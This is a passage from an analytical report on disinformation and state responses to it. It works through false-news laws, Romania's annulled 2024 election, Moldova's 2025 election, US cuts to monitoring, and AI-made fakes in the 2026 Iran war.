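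The cases show how a law could lower trust. Russia fined a journalist, Aleksandr Pichugin, for a post on the messaging app Telegram that blamed an Orthodox church for spreading Covid-19. If readers think such a report was true, they learn that the state punishes inconvenient facts, and if other reporters become cautious, the news itself becomes less reliable. In Malaysia, by contrast, after a court fined the news site Malaysiakini about $124,000 over readers' comments, supporters paid the fine through crowdfunding. Punishing an outlet can rally its readers, much as a lesson about AI fakes led German subscribers to return to their newspaper.

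### Narrow rules and courts

Not every rule against false content is a tool of censorship. Forged polling notices and scams using celebrities' faces do direct harm, and existing laws on fraud or libel often work too slowly to stop them. International experts on free expression accept restrictions that are narrow, serve a legitimate purpose and carry proportionate penalties. Lim and Bradshaw say many of the laws they examined fail this test, but they support spending on media education and rules that make platforms more transparent.

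France's 2018 law shows how court supervision can limit the removal of content. In the three months before a national election, a judge can order the removal of false claims within 48 hours, but only if the claims are manifestly misleading and someone is spreading them deliberately, on a large scale and by artificial means. Two opposition politicians brought the first case in 2019, over a tweet in which the interior minister, Christophe Castaner, said that protesters had attacked a Paris hospital. The court refused to order the tweet's removal, finding that it was exaggerated but had some basis in fact.

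The Castaner case supports the criticism that the law is too narrow to be useful. But a ministry with the power to decide for itself would be very unlikely to have considered a complaint against its own minister. Independent courts and strict definitions make wrongful removals rarer and let people see why a claim stayed up or came down, which should weaken link 3. They also make decisions slower, and a story like those about Zelenskyy's luxury purchases has most of its effect within a week. These protections also depend on the courts staying independent. GIGA warns that would-be autocrats could misuse even well-intentioned laws, including those of 11 EU countries.

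### Comparing countries

Together, the two records give mixed evidence for link 3. In line with the link, Greece and Hungary, where trust in news is lowest, are on Lim and Bradshaw's list of countries with false-news laws, and Finland is not. But Denmark is also on the list, and more than half of Danes trust the news. Germany and Britain aren't on it, and both have lost a great deal of trust since 2015. Of the four countries where trust fell most sharply in 2026, the Philippines and Thailand are on the list, while Ireland and Peru are not.

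Even a clear pattern would be hard to interpret, because things other than the law can lower trust. War can bring censorship and propaganda at once, as in Russia, which widened its false-news laws after invading Ukraine in 2022. Polarisation can make a government want to punish critics and make citizens distrust outlets that favour the other side. A country with little press freedom may have low trust because its news was poor long before the law. NUNS, the Serbian journalists' association, notes in its *2026 Digital News Report* (2026) that people take a negative view of public broadcasters mainly in countries where those broadcasters face political attacks or funding cuts. People in Italy, Croatia, France, Slovakia and Serbia thought, on balance, that public service news had a bad effect on their country. A politician who passes a false-news law may also be attacking the national broadcaster,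 and those attacks could lower trust even if the law did not.

Comparing changes over time removes some of these problems, because a country's long-standing traits don't change when it passes a law. But small effects would still go undetected. Suppose trust in each country typically moves up or down by about five points a year for unrelated reasons. With ten countries that passed a law and ten that didn't, the difference between the groups would have a standard error of about 2.2 points, so only an effect of more than four points would be distinguishable from chance.

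The trust surveys also leave out many of the countries where link 3 should be strongest. Neither Egypt nor China is among the Reuters Institute's 48 markets, and people surveyed in such countries may be afraid to admit that they distrust official news. The institute's main question is about news in general, so if a ban makes people doubt state television and value an independent website more, the two changes could cancel out in the average.

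Repeals could offer a better test, since they interrupt link 3 while much else stays the same. Malaysia passed its false-news law in 2018 and repealed it the following year. But prosecutors kept using older laws, so the repeal did little to change the risk of publishing. If distrust held steady afterwards, that would be weak evidence of the law's effect.

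## Case reports from elections

The history of a single election can show the order of events, which annual averages hide. Romania, Moldova and the United States handled foreign influence operations differently. Romania annulled a presidential election after the first round. Moldova exposed and blocked operations during a campaign it had prepared for. The United States closed most of the federal offices it had set up to monitor such operations. In these histories, a link in the loop counts as documented if public records show that it happened, inferred if only indirect evidence supports it, and absent if there is no sign of it.

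### Romania annuls an election

Călin Georgescu, a far-right outsider who said he had spent nothing on his campaign, won the first round of Romania's presidential election on 24 November 2024 with 22.9 per cent of the vote. Elena Lasconi, a pro-European liberal, came second, 2,740 votes ahead of the prime minister, Marcel Ciolacu. The top two were due to meet in a runoff on 8 December. Verfassungsblog (2024), a website on constitutional law, and the Venice Commission's *Urgent Report on the Cancellation of Election Results by Constitutional Courts* (2025), from the Council of Europe's legal advisers, record what happened next:

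- 27 November: Two candidates asked the Constitutional Court to annul the result, alleging that rivals had broken campaign finance rules and deceived voters.
- 28 November: The court ordered a recount of every ballot. The intelligence services reported to the national defence council, which did not publish their findings.
- 2 December: The court confirmed the result and allowed the runoff to go ahead.
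- 4 December: President Klaus Iohannis declassified the intelligence, and prosecutors opened an investigation.
- 6 December: The court, acting on its own initiative, annulled the whole election and ordered a new one.

Romania's intelligence services described an "aggressive Russian hybrid operation", according to PISM's *Constitutional Court Nullifies Romania's Presidential Election*. They alleged that Georgescu had received more than €1 million in donations and that about 25,000 paid TikTok accounts had worked on his behalf, along with more than 100 influencers with over 8 million followers in total.

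It is unclear how much of this involved AI. The court named AI as one of the means of manipulation, but *Annulment of the electoral process for the election of the President* (Dobrescu, 2025) summarises the court's reasoning without giving any figure for AI-made content. The court's specific complaints were that campaign material lacked the labels required for electoral advertising, that someone had exploited the platforms' algorithms, and that Georgescu's declared budget of zero was not credible. None of these requires generative AI, since a paid influencer praising a real candidate can break all the same rules.

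Link 2 is therefore documented, but link 1 is only inferred. Polls a few weeks before the vote had put Georgescu in single figures, so his support rose quickly, and TikTok is a plausible cause. But many Romanians were angry with the governing parties, and some would have voted for an outsider without seeing a paid video.

### The arguments over the annulment

Defenders of the annulment can point to the European standards that the Venice Commission applies, under which a court may annul an election if irregularities "may have affected the outcome". Requiring proof that they did would be too strict a test. The Commission also says that foreign influence can do as much harm as rule-breaking by candidates. If judges could never act on serious campaign violations, the rules on funding and fair access would have no force.

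The first-round figures support this argument. Georgescu finished about 350,000 votes ahead of Ciolacu, so unlawful promotion would have had to win him roughly one in six of his 2.1 million votes to get him into the runoff. It could much more easily have determined his opponent, since taking just 3,000 more votes from Ciolacu than from Lasconi would have been enough to put her in the runoff instead of Ciolacu.

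Critics of the annulment can use the same standards. The Venice Commission says that an annulment must rest on clearly established facts, and that a court acting on its own initiative must show what evidence it relied on and why it believes the irregularities may have affected the result. It lists Romania among the countries that appear to require a probable, not just possible, effect on the result. Dobrescu's summary of the ruling contains no estimate of the number of votes affected. The evidence came from intelligence notes, and the court had confirmed the result only four days before annulling it. *Venice Commission*, by the Romanian human rights group APADOR-CH, adds that nobody could appeal the ruling.

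The evidence of Russian involvement was especially weak. Brussels Signal (2025), a news site, quotes Gabriel Elefteriu of the Council on Geostrategy, who said the documents contained "no concrete evidence of Russian interference". In December 2024 Romanian journalists reported that tax investigators had traced one of the influencer campaigns that helped Georgescu to the National Liberal Party, a member of the governing coalition. The party said someone had hijacked its campaign. The European Court of Human Rights rejected Georgescu's appeal, but this doesn't settle the dispute, because the court has not applied the Convention's right to free elections to presidential contests.

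Undeclared money and unlabelled advertising are the best grounds for the annulment, because a court can check both without establishing who was behind them. Disinformation is a weaker ground. The Venice Commission finds it hard to see how the content of candidates' campaign messages could justify an annulment, since politicians routinely call each other's claims false. The funding argument also has a limit, because nobody can count the votes that an unlabelled video wins. Austria's Constitutional Court annulled a presidential runoff in 2016 over procedural faults, such as irregularities in counting postal votes, which it could establish without guessing what had influenced voters.

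### The barred candidate and the rerun

The December ruling did not stop Georgescu from standing again, and his support rose to around 40 per cent in polls in early 2025. Most of the rise is explained by a merger of his supporters with those of George Simion, leader of the nationalist party AUR, rather than by a backlash against the annulment. Simion had endorsed him by then, and the two men had won 36.8 per cent between them in November.

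In late February 2025 prosecutors placed Georgescu under criminal investigation for offences that included actions against the constitutional order. On 9 March the electoral bureau rejected his candidacy, relying partly on the December ruling, and two days later the Constitutional Court upheld the decision. Excluding the winner of the annulled vote was a heavier response than the annulment itself, but it is not clear that lost trust provoked it. Even if Romanians had fully accepted the annulment, the authorities would still have had to decide whether to let a popular candidate whom they suspected of crimes run.

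Simion stood in Georgescu's place and won the first round of the rerun on 4 May with 41 per cent. Nicușor Dan, the pro-European mayor of Bucharest, beat him in the runoff on 18 May by 53.6 per cent to 46.4. Simion then asked the Constitutional Court to annul this result too, alleging interference by France and Moldova, and the judges unanimously refused. His petition is the best-documented example of link 4 in the Romanian case. The court had accepted foreign influence as part of the background to the earlier annulment, and within six months a losing candidate used the same argument. The refusal limited the damage by showing that an allegation alone would not overturn an election.

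The European Union used a slower process, enforcement of the Digital Services Act. The Jersey Evening Post (2024) reports that the European Commission had already acted against TikTok under the act by the day of the annulment. On 17 December 2024 the Commission opened formal proceedings to examine whether TikTok had done enough about election risks in its recommendation system and its handling of political advertising. Such a case can change how a platform treats every candidate without requiring officials to decide which videos are true, but it can't produce a remedy in the two weeks between election rounds.

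Foreign critics made the annulment an international issue. Digi24's *Doi ani de la anularea alegerilor prezidențiale din 2024 și niciun raport* (2026), from a Romanian news channel, notes that Brussels defended the decision, while the Kremlin and the American vice-president, JD Vance, criticised it. At the Munich Security Conference in February 2025, Vance argued that if a little foreign advertising could destroy a democracy, it was not very strong to begin with. Their motives differed, but both could use a decision by Romania's own court. The annulment was more useful to Moscow than an invented story because it had really happened and nobody could debunk it.

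### Two years without a report

By December 2026 Dan, now president, had not published the report he had promised on the annulment. In September he had explained why he wanted to wait (Ionescu, 2026, *Nicușor Dan spune de ce nu a publicat încă raportul*). In November he said in Brussels that Russian interference was not the reason the court annulled the election. Within hours he clarified that Moscow had nevertheless tried to manipulate the election (Elbers, 2026, *2024*). The two statements are compatible, since the ruling does not explicitly mention foreign influence. But many Romanians had heard for two years that Russia was the reason, and when a president has to correct himself on this subject, an honest explanation sounds like a change of story.

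Criticism of the annulment now comes from well beyond Georgescu's supporters. Lasconi, who lost her own place in a runoff, accused "the system" of throwing away people's votes (Coșlea, 2026, *Elena Lasconi, atac la Nicușor Dan*). Augustin Zegrean, a former president of the Constitutional Court, called the annulment a black mark in the court's history (Novacovici, 2026, *INTERVIU Fost președinte CCR*). A political scientist said it was still unclear what state institutions had known about Georgescu's campaign before the vote (Ungureanu, 2026, *INTERVIU. „Ce am văzut la anularea alegerilor a fost disperarea instituțiilor statului”*). The court's current president, Simina Tănăsescu, defends the ruling and says it drew the world's attention to the risks of digital technology and AI (Ilie, 2026, *Președinta CCR vorbește despre anularea alegerilor din 2024*).

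These statements show that the annulment divided Romania's political class, but not how far public trust fell. Voting figures are an indirect measure of that. The Venice Commission had warned in general terms that annulling elections over minor misconduct could cause mistrust of the courts and lower turnout in repeat elections. The Romanian senator Victoria Stoiciu similarly argues in *O senatoare independentă după ieșirile lui Nicușor Dan* (2026) that the annulment and official dishonesty lead to apathy. Yet turnout was 53 per cent in both the annulled first round and its repeat, and rose to 65 per cent in the May runoff. Simion's share of the vote in the repeated first round was only about four percentage points above his and Georgescu's combined share in November.

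The annulment therefore did not make Romanians stop voting, and at most it moved a modest share of them to the nationalist camp. This doesn't rule out a loss of trust, because people may vote in greater numbers when they are angry or afraid, and turnout reflects short-term stakes better than slow disillusionment. Link 3 is plausible in Romania but still only inferred.

The missing report sustains link 4. Crangasu (2026) argues in *Nicușor Dan dă muniție AUR prin tergiversarea raportului privind anularea alegerilor* that the delay gives Simion a campaign theme. Georgescu's trial may do the same. Dumitrescu (2026) reports in *Romania’s High Court clears trial of far-right ex-candidate Georgescu* that the High Court ruled in August 2026 that the trial of Georgescu, the mercenary leader Horațiu Potra and 20 other defendants could go ahead. By late November Georgescu was under house arrest again.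 A public trial could at last test some of the evidence, but an acquittal, or a conviction on charges that have little to do with TikTok, would do little to justify the annulment.

### Moldova prepares for an attack

The government of Moldova, a former Soviet republic of about 2.4 million people, knew much earlier that its parliamentary election of 28 September 2025 would be a target. In autumn 2024 police said that a network run by Ilan Șor, a fugitive businessman based in Moscow, had sent about $39 million to some 138,000 Moldovans to influence a presidential election and a referendum on joining the EU. The referendum passed with 50.4 per cent of the vote, and the pro-European president, Maia Sandu, won re-election. Her government then had almost a year to prepare for the parliamentary election.

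The campaigns against her party used both money and online content. An undercover BBC reporter joined a network that offered people about $170 a month to post pro-Russian messages on TikTok and Facebook. Its organisers told recruits to write their posts with ChatGPT. The BBC linked the network to at least 90 TikTok accounts, whose videos had more than 23 million views that year. This is about ten views per person in the country, although some viewers lived abroad and many must have watched repeatedly.

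Other operations also used AI. Drozdiak (2026), in *Russia, China and Iran Harness AI for US Midterm Disinformation*, reports that Anthropic disabled accounts that had used Claude to create and distribute material for Russian state media, some of which amplified fabricated claims about Sandu. These cases show that operators used AI for writing and distribution, but not what share of the content AI produced. AI did not replace the paid recruits who posted the content.

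Since 2022 the Moldovan state had suspended the licences of a dozen television channels and blocked Russian news sites. During the campaign, Sandu and the police repeatedly described the methods they expected Russia to use, including vote-buying and paid protests. On 22 September 2025 police carried out about 250 raids and detained 74 people over an alleged plan for unrest. On 26 September, two days before the vote, the electoral commission excluded two pro-Russian parties, Heart of Moldova and Greater Moldova, amid allegations of illegal funding.

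Sandu's party, PAS, won 50.2 per cent of the vote and 55 of the 101 seats. The main pro-Russian bloc won 24 per cent. Igor Dodon, one of its leaders, claimed victory before the count finished and called a protest outside parliament, which drew only a small crowd. Turnout was 52 per cent, up from 48 per cent at the 2021 parliamentary election. Support for PAS fell by less than three points over the same period, despite high inflation and an energy crisis.

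These figures give no sign that the response caused a collapse in trust, but they don't prove that trust held. The losing side had good reason to be suspicious. Observers from the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe found the election competitive and the foreign interference serious, but they criticised the late exclusions for leaving the parties too little time to appeal effectively. The authorities also opened only 12 polling stations for residents of Transnistria, the Russian-backed breakaway region, and two in Russia, compared with 75 in Italy. Officials cited security and expected demand, but a pro-Russian voter could reasonably have suspected the government of making it easier for its own supporters to vote.

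The bans do show a cycle of attack and response. The Constitutional Court outlawed Șor's original party in June 2023. He set up a new bloc in Moscow, and the electoral commission refused to register it for the 2025 election. Investigators then linked Greater Moldova to his network, and the commission excluded it as well. But this cycle can continue without any change in public trust, because a wealthy organiser with a foreign sponsor can keep founding parties even if every voter approves of the bans.

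### How Moldova differed from Romania

The clearest difference is timing. Most Moldovan measures came before anyone had voted, so people who disliked a ban could still vote for another party. The main pro-Russian bloc, for example, stayed on the ballot without Heart of Moldova, one of its member parties. Romania's court acted after more than 9 million people had voted and cancelled all their votes, including those for candidates nobody had accused of anything.

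Moldova's voters had also heard specific warnings. When police announced that someone was paying for votes, citizens who had received such an offer could check the claim against their own experience. Romanians learned of the alleged operation from intelligence summaries released ten days after the first round, and the Constitutional Court annulled the election two days later. Experiments on official rebuttals in China suggest that solid evidence helps a government restore trust after a rumour, and Moldova had more evidence than Romania that ordinary people could recognise.

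However, Moldova's apparent success may owe a lot to the victory of the governing party, PAS. The state never had to decide whether to accept an opposition win that it blamed on Moscow. If PAS had narrowly lost, its warnings would have given its supporters a reason to reject the count, and the government might have been tempted to annul the election, as Romania's court did. A prepared response is easier to judge after the governing party loses, because observers can see whether officials hand over power.

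### The United States mistakes a real story for a fake

In the United States, the most damaging mistake was restricting genuine material that people suspected was foreign disinformation. After Russia's interference in the 2016 election, federal agencies began warning social media companies about foreign operations. Before the 2020 election, the FBI told them to expect hacked material. On 14 October 2020, the *New York Post* published emails from a laptop that had belonged to Hunter Biden, the son of the Democratic candidate, Joe Biden. Twitter blocked links to the story for about two days, and Facebook limited its spread while waiting for fact-checkers to review it.

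Five days after the Hunter Biden laptop story appeared, 51 former intelligence officials signed a letter saying the story had the "classic earmarks" of a Russian information operation. They added that they had no evidence of Russian involvement, but many readers took away only the first part. The FBI had held the laptop since December 2019 and declined to comment on it. News organisations later authenticated many of the emails, and federal prosecutors used the laptop as evidence at Hunter Biden's trial in 2024.

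In this documented case of link 1, fear of disinformation, rather than disinformation itself, changed what people doubted. AI played no part. The companies decided to block the story and the letter came from private citizens, so neither was a state response. The FBI's earlier warnings were a state response, and they had made a false alarm more likely. The people who raised the alarm may have been sincere, unlike those who exploit the liar's dividend. But the effect on readers who later learned that the emails were real was much the same as that of a false denial.

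### The censorship dispute

The laptop story became part of a wider argument about government pressure on platforms, much of it concerning posts about Covid-19. In 2022 the Department of Homeland Security announced a Disinformation Governance Board, which it paused within three weeks and later abolished after critics compared it to a ministry of truth. The same year, Missouri, Louisiana and several social media users sued the federal government. In July 2023 a federal judge ordered many officials to stop urging platforms to remove lawful speech. An appeals court narrowed the order.

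In June 2024, in *Murthy v. Missouri*, the Supreme Court voted six to three to overturn an order limiting how federal officials could communicate with social media platforms. The majority held that the plaintiffs lacked standing, meaning they had not shown the kind of injury that would entitle them to sue for such an order. It did not decide whether officials had violated the right to free speech. Platforms had their own policies and had begun to restrict some of the posts before officials contacted them, so the plaintiffs could not show that government pressure had caused the restrictions or was likely to cause more. The three dissenters thought that at least one plaintiff had standing and that officials had probably broken the law.

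The ruling therefore neither proves that the federal work was censorship nor shows that the Supreme Court approved it. The justices faced much the same difficulty as anyone who studies how disinformation and state responses reinforce each other, because when a company and a government both want a post removed, it is hard to tell which of them caused the removal.

The US government responded soon afterwards by cutting back its work against disinformation. Congress let the State Department's counter-disinformation centre expire in December 2024, and the department closed its successor in April 2025. In February 2025 the Justice Department disbanded the FBI's Foreign Influence Task Force, and the cybersecurity agency CISA stopped its work on election disinformation. In August the Director of National Intelligence announced plans to dismantle the Foreign Malign Influence Center. Drozdiak reports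 that the Trump administration justified the closures by arguing that such programmes curtailed free speech.

Link 3 is documented here as a political backlash. It is harder to find in general measures of trust, because confidence in American elections depends heavily on who wins. Trump's voters regained their confidence in the count when he won in 2024, while the disputed offices were still open. Contrary to link 4, the backlash led to a lighter state response, which should weaken a loop that runs through state action.

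### The midterms without the monitors

Before the midterm elections of 3 November 2026, American intelligence agencies were tracking foreign campaigns. People familiar with the intelligence told Drozdiak that Russia was trying to discredit members of Congress who supported Ukraine, China was targeting particular races, and Iran was trying to undermine faith in the electoral system as a whole. They saw no evidence of attempts to interfere with vote counts. OpenAI and Anthropic had caught operators using their chatbots to plan and write campaigns elsewhere, but it was not clear whether the same methods were being used against the midterms, so AI's share of the content is unknown.

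The main gap was in getting this information to election officials. CNN interviewed nearly a dozen election security experts and reported that federal channels for warning those officials were at their weakest since the 2016 vote (quoted in Political Wire, *Election Officials Brace for Foreign Threats*, 2026). State officials also said they had lost federal cybersecurity support (Raw Story, *'Keeps me up at night'*, 2026). *Trump admin's retreat from foreign-influence fight is weakening US defenses, sources say* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports similar complaints from industry. Democratic lawmakers instead asked platforms and AI developers for stronger safeguards (DiMolfetta, *Democrats warn tech firms of election security 'backsliding' ahead of midterms*, 2026).

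A White House spokeswoman told Drozdiak that the administration was protecting elections by prosecuting election crimes and making election infrastructure more secure. The administration also continued to talk about foreign threats. In July 2026, President Trump used a prime-time address to accuse China of having sought to influence the 2020 election. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Are the U.S. Midterms Vulnerable to Foreign Meddling?* notes that he gave no evidence of miscounted ballots or disruption, and that the Chinese actions he cited involved legally acquiring voter rolls.

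The closures removed routine monitoring but left the president free to issue his own warnings. The news site News From The States (2026) reports that by October, senior Democrats on the congressional intelligence committees were preparing in case Trump alleged foreign interference to discredit unfavourable results. They wanted to be able to reach intelligence chiefs immediately if he did. The scenario they feared was close to what happened in Romania when Simion lost, except that an American president would have far more power to act on such a claim. Because this was a fear about the future, it is not evidence that link 4 had operated.

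### Restored speech or lost defence

Supporters of the closures can argue that the monitoring system failed its most important test when it helped create an atmosphere in which companies suppressed a true story about a candidate's family in the last weeks of a presidential campaign. The public also can't easily check warnings given in private meetings. A company that depends on the government's goodwill may treat an official's suggestion as an order, and the person whose post disappears may never learn that an official was involved. On this view, closing the offices removed a cause of distrust, and citizens can judge foreign propaganda for themselves.

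Opponents reply that the closures went much further than the complaint required. Analysts can track a Russian operation or warn a county clerk about it without anyone having to delete an American's post. The government could have banned requests to remove lawful speech and kept the analysts. Bret Schafer of the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research group, told Drozdiak that the United States had "ramped down" as its adversaries' capabilities increased. The free-speech explanation is also less convincing because the administration has since threatened broadcasters over their war coverage.

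Some of the strongest warnings come from people with a stake in the old system. Jessica Brandt, whose views inform the Council on Foreign Relations article, directed the Foreign Malign Influence Center during the 2024 election. She is well placed to know what the center did but unlikely to be neutral about its closure.

Private researchers now do part of what the offices did. In October 2024, federal agencies took about a day to attribute to Russia a fabricated video of someone destroying ballots in Pennsylvania. In October 2026, the government did not publicly attribute the fabricated video about the Texas candidate James Talarico, but the company Graphika did so just as quickly. However, a private company can't brief officials on classified intelligence, and local clerks may not know whom to call. Losing these channels probably matters more than any loss of speed in public attribution.

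In the simple model of the loop, suppose that before the closures each round of campaigns added 4 points of distrust and the loop gain was 0.5, so distrust settled at 8 points. If ending the state's response cuts the gain to zero, distrust settles at whatever the campaigns add by themselves. The closures then reduce distrust only if each round now adds less than 8 points, twice the earlier amount, so supporters of the closures would be right if it adds 6 and opponents would be right if it adds 10. Nobody knows the real numbers, and closing the monitoring offices has made it harder to find out.

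### Comparing the three countries

The three records document state responses much better than they document what those responses did to public trust.

| Link | Romania | Moldova | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. False content, or fear of it, changes belief, talk or doubt | Inferred from Georgescu's sudden rise | Inferred from large online audiences | Documented for fear in the laptop case, inferred for foreign campaigns in 2026 |
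| 2. The state responds | Documented | Documented | Documented, then largely withdrawn |
| 3. The response lowers trust | Inferred from criticism across the political spectrum | Inferred at most, from complaints about late bans | Documented as a political backlash, inferred for the wider public |
| 4. Lower trust helps the next campaign or false denial, or provokes a heavier response | Documented as a campaign theme and in Simion's petition, inferred for votes | Absent, since repeated bans followed new parties and not lost trust | Absent for a heavier response, inferred for help to foreign campaigns |
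| Role of AI | Named by the court, amount unknown | Used for writing and distribution, share unknown | None in the laptop case, share unknown in 2026 |

After its strong response, Romania went through two years of argument, saw a nationalist candidate nearly win, and peacefully transferred power to a pro-European president. Moldova had prepared its response, and its election produced a clear result and a small protest. After the American withdrawal, officials complained of gaps in their defences, but no one has shown that foreign campaigns changed the midterms. The Council on Foreign Relations article notes that too many things influence voters for anyone to isolate the effect of an influence operation.

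Circumstances shaped how Romania and Moldova each responded, so comparing their outcomes can't show that preparation works best. Romania took a drastic step because it discovered the problem late, in the middle of an election whose front-runner alarmed the authorities. Moldova could prepare because it had survived a similar attack the year before. Romania may have fared worse because its situation was already worse, and its response may still have helped.

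The three countries also differ in many other ways. Moldova borders a country at war, has Russian troops on its territory and has many citizens working in the EU. Romania was already in the EU, and its governing parties were deeply unpopular. In the United States, the two main parties disagree about whether the original threat was serious. Any of these differences could explain the changes in trust and voting, and three countries are too few to separate their effects from that of the state response.

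Comparisons within one country would be more informative. Some American states lost more federal help than others, and some replaced it with their own money. Researchers could remove much of the effect of who won by comparing confidence in the count among supporters of the same party across these states, before and after the cuts. If Romania published its report, researchers could also survey the same people before and after its release to see whether a late but detailed explanation restores any of the trust that may have been lost because of the annulment.

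## Case reports from wars

People most need reliable news in war, but war removes many of the checks on officials' claims that exist in a disputed election, such as a public count, opposition parties and usually a court. In June 2025, during twelve days of fighting between Israel and Iran, a man in Tehran's Sattar Khan neighbourhood told the human rights group WITNESS that Israel had nothing to do with people like him. *Iran-Israel AI War Propaganda Is a Warning to the World* (Alimardani and Gregory, 2025) reports that Israeli strikes had killed a 23-year-old poet and her family in the same neighbourhood days earlier. Iran had cut almost all internet access, so people depended on state news, which played down the bombing.

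A shutdown also makes it more reasonable to doubt a clip. Suppose people post 900 genuine clips and 100 fakes a day. If a shutdown stops 95 per cent of the genuine clips while people abroad keep making fakes, only 45 genuine clips remain, and fakes rise from 10 to 69 per cent of the total. Someone who dismisses every clip, and was wrong nine times in ten before the shutdown, is now right more often than not, which also makes false denials more believable.

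When a government is at war, its defence ministry supplies much of the information about its own strikes and losses, while other officials decide which reports endanger troops or count as enemy propaganda. Some secrecy is justified because film of a missile landing can help the enemy correct its aim, but secrecy rules can also hide the ministry's mistakes. War may also weaken link 3, because people under attack may forgive censorship that they would resent in peacetime.

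### The first days of the 2026 Iran war

On 28 February 2026, the United States and Israel attacked Iran and killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Iran shut down the internet the same day. In the southern city of Minab, at least one American missile struck the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school, which shared a walled compound with a Revolutionary Guard base. It was the deadliest reported strike of the war, according to the Associated Press' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* (2026).

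On 4 March Shayan Sardarizadeh, who checks war footage for BBC Verify, said the conflict might already have set a record for the number of viral AI-made images and videos. The European Broadcasting Union's *AI on the frontlines* quotes his remark, which was an experienced fact-checker's impression rather than a count.

Much of the AI material from Iran's side showed successes that had not happened. After a small laundry-room fire on the American aircraft carrier USS Gerald R. Ford, an AI-made video of its deck in flames spread on Instagram. ASL19's *Iran's Information War* reports this case, drawing on work by Factnameh, an Iranian fact-checking organisation based in Canada. The Tehran Times, a state-linked English-language newspaper, posted AI-made satellite images of an American radar in Qatar that an Iranian drone had supposedly destroyed. The post got almost a million views, according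 to the Reuters Institute's *Trolling, memes and deepfakes*.

Other deceptions did not need AI. State media presented the wreck of a Russian-made drone, painted black, as that of an advanced American drone. A real video of an Indian jet crashing at the Dubai Airshow in 2025 circulated as proof that an American F-16 had been shot down. ASL19 notes that recycled footage gets past people's initial suspicion because it is real.

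Iran's opponents used AI too. A video on Israeli Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu's official account showed him urging Iranians in Farsi to take to the streets. The images were real, but the voice was AI-generated, and Netanyahu does not speak Farsi. The White House mixed real strike footage with clips from films and video games. Its videos glorified the war without inventing battles, but they did little to help people treat official footage as evidence.

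Some doctored pictures got past professional editors. AI-manipulated photographs from an Iranian agency, SalamPix, reached *Der Spiegel* and the broadcaster RTL through a French agency and then several others. DW, Germany's international broadcaster, reports that many photo agencies then blocked SalamPix or issued warnings. Blocking the agency should protect readers from more doctored pictures, but it also cuts off a source of images from a country that most foreign journalists could not enter.

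### Genuine pictures of the Minab school

The first attempts to discredit the Minab footage did not involve AI. A viral post on X claimed that a video of the ruined school came from a 2014 attack in Peshawar, Pakistan. X's chatbot, Grok, endorsed the false claim, but DW's *Fact check* (2026) established by 4 March that the video was genuine. Other posts blamed a stray Iranian missile. *Investigating Israeli Claims of an Iranian Missile Strike on Minab School* (2026), by the Arab fact-checking site Misbar, describes an Israeli campaign that spread this version. Thai PBS's *Images of alleged IRGC missile on Minab’s school* reports that pictures offered as evidence for it came from an unrelated event.

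Mahsa Alimardani of WITNESS told the Reuters Institute that Iranian opposition media and accounts run by Iranians abroad soon dismissed verified images of the victims as AI-generated or recycled. They based this on how the pictures looked, complaining, for example, that the lighting was too good. The claims spread widely before investigators confirmed that the images were authentic.

Many of these people may have been sincere, so this is a clearer case of perceived deepfakes than of the liar's dividend. Social media users had already claimed that injured civilians in other wartime photographs were actors wearing make-up. Factnameh found no evidence of this. It attributes such theories partly to the Iranian government's record of fabricating stories about the deaths of its own citizens, such as Kian Pirfalak and Nika Shakarami, who died during the 2022 protests. The government had also banned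 the public from filming strikes or their aftermath, so many of the available pictures came from photographers it had licensed.

This case is the war's closest example of links 2, 3 and 4 occurring in sequence. The state restricted filming, the restriction made the remaining pictures look like propaganda, and people then rejected real evidence. This benefited the governments bombing Iran rather than the one that had imposed the ban. But Factnameh inferred the cause from what people wrote online and from Iran's recent history. Without a survey, nobody can tell how much of the distrust came from the ban and how much was already there.

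Some of the images were fake, which also made the denials easier. Iran's embassy in Austria posted an AI-made picture of a blood-spattered schoolbag. A fake image of graves for the children spread in Britain, where the politician Zarah Sultana was among those who shared it. The earliest account Full Fact could find posting it had said it was AI-generated and symbolic, but later viewers took it for a photograph. People who called these pictures fake were right, although the strike had happened.

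Iran's government then used a real event for propaganda. A Minab resident told the Associated Press that all the victims' parents had to take part in a state funeral. Iran's negotiators called their team "Minab 168", after the official death toll. People used to discounting official Iranian claims had reason to doubt that number, but it was roughly right. Airwars, a British group that investigates civilian casualties, later put the toll between 157 and 168. Claims from a source that often lies are weak evidence, but they can still be true, and general scepticism doesn't help people identify the true ones.

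President Trump's denials of responsibility for Minab did not depend on AI, and a politician could have made them in any earlier war. The Korea Times (2026) reports that he first suggested Iran might have hit the school, and then said he could "live with" whatever the investigation found. By 12 March a preliminary American assessment had found the United States at fault, according to Michigan Public's *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (2026). In late June Trump still said, "I don't think it was us", because there had been missiles "flying all over the place". His denials resemble the flat denials that worked almost as well as claims of misinformation in the American experiments.

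### Trump's accusation of 15 March

On 14 March Brendan Carr, chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, which licenses American broadcasters, warned stations to "correct course" on their coverage before their licences came up for renewal. The next day Trump accused Western news organisations of "close coordination" with Iran to spread AI-generated fake news. Cai (2026) reported for Reuters, in *Trump accuses Iran of using AI to spread disinformation*, that Trump offered no evidence of coordination. Trump gave three examples of Iranian deception in a social media post and a conversation with reporters.

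One false claim was that Iran had shown "kamikaze boats" that did not exist. Reuters had verified images, filmed from the Iraqi port of Basra, in which Iranian boats loaded with explosives appeared to attack two fuel tankers. At least one crew member died.

Trump also said that Iran had used AI to depict a successful attack on the carrier USS Abraham Lincoln. This accusation had some basis, because fake videos of the ship burning had spread widely and Iranian state media had claimed a strike. But few Western outlets had repeated that claim, so it was weak evidence that they were colluding with Iran. Trump nevertheless said that publications that spread the story should be charged with treason.

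Trump also said that images of 250,000 Iranians at a rally for the new supreme leader, Mojtaba Khamenei, were "totally AI generated" and that the rally never took place. Cai's brief search found no Western report with that figure, but many outlets had published genuine photographs of crowds in Tehran. One X account had already claimed that one such photograph, in the *New York Times*, was AI-generated, but PolitiFact confirmed that a photojournalist had taken it. Trump did not say which images he meant, so some may have been fake, but crowds had gathered in Tehran.

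He may have believed some of what he said. Ward reports in *How misinformation and AI deepfakes on social media*, a Euronews article, that the videos of the burning carrier were so convincing that he called his generals to ask whether they were real. Someone who has just had to check one frightening video has good reason to doubt the next, including a real one of exploding boats. On that reading, fakes changed what a president doubted (link 1), and he responded by threatening the press (link 2).

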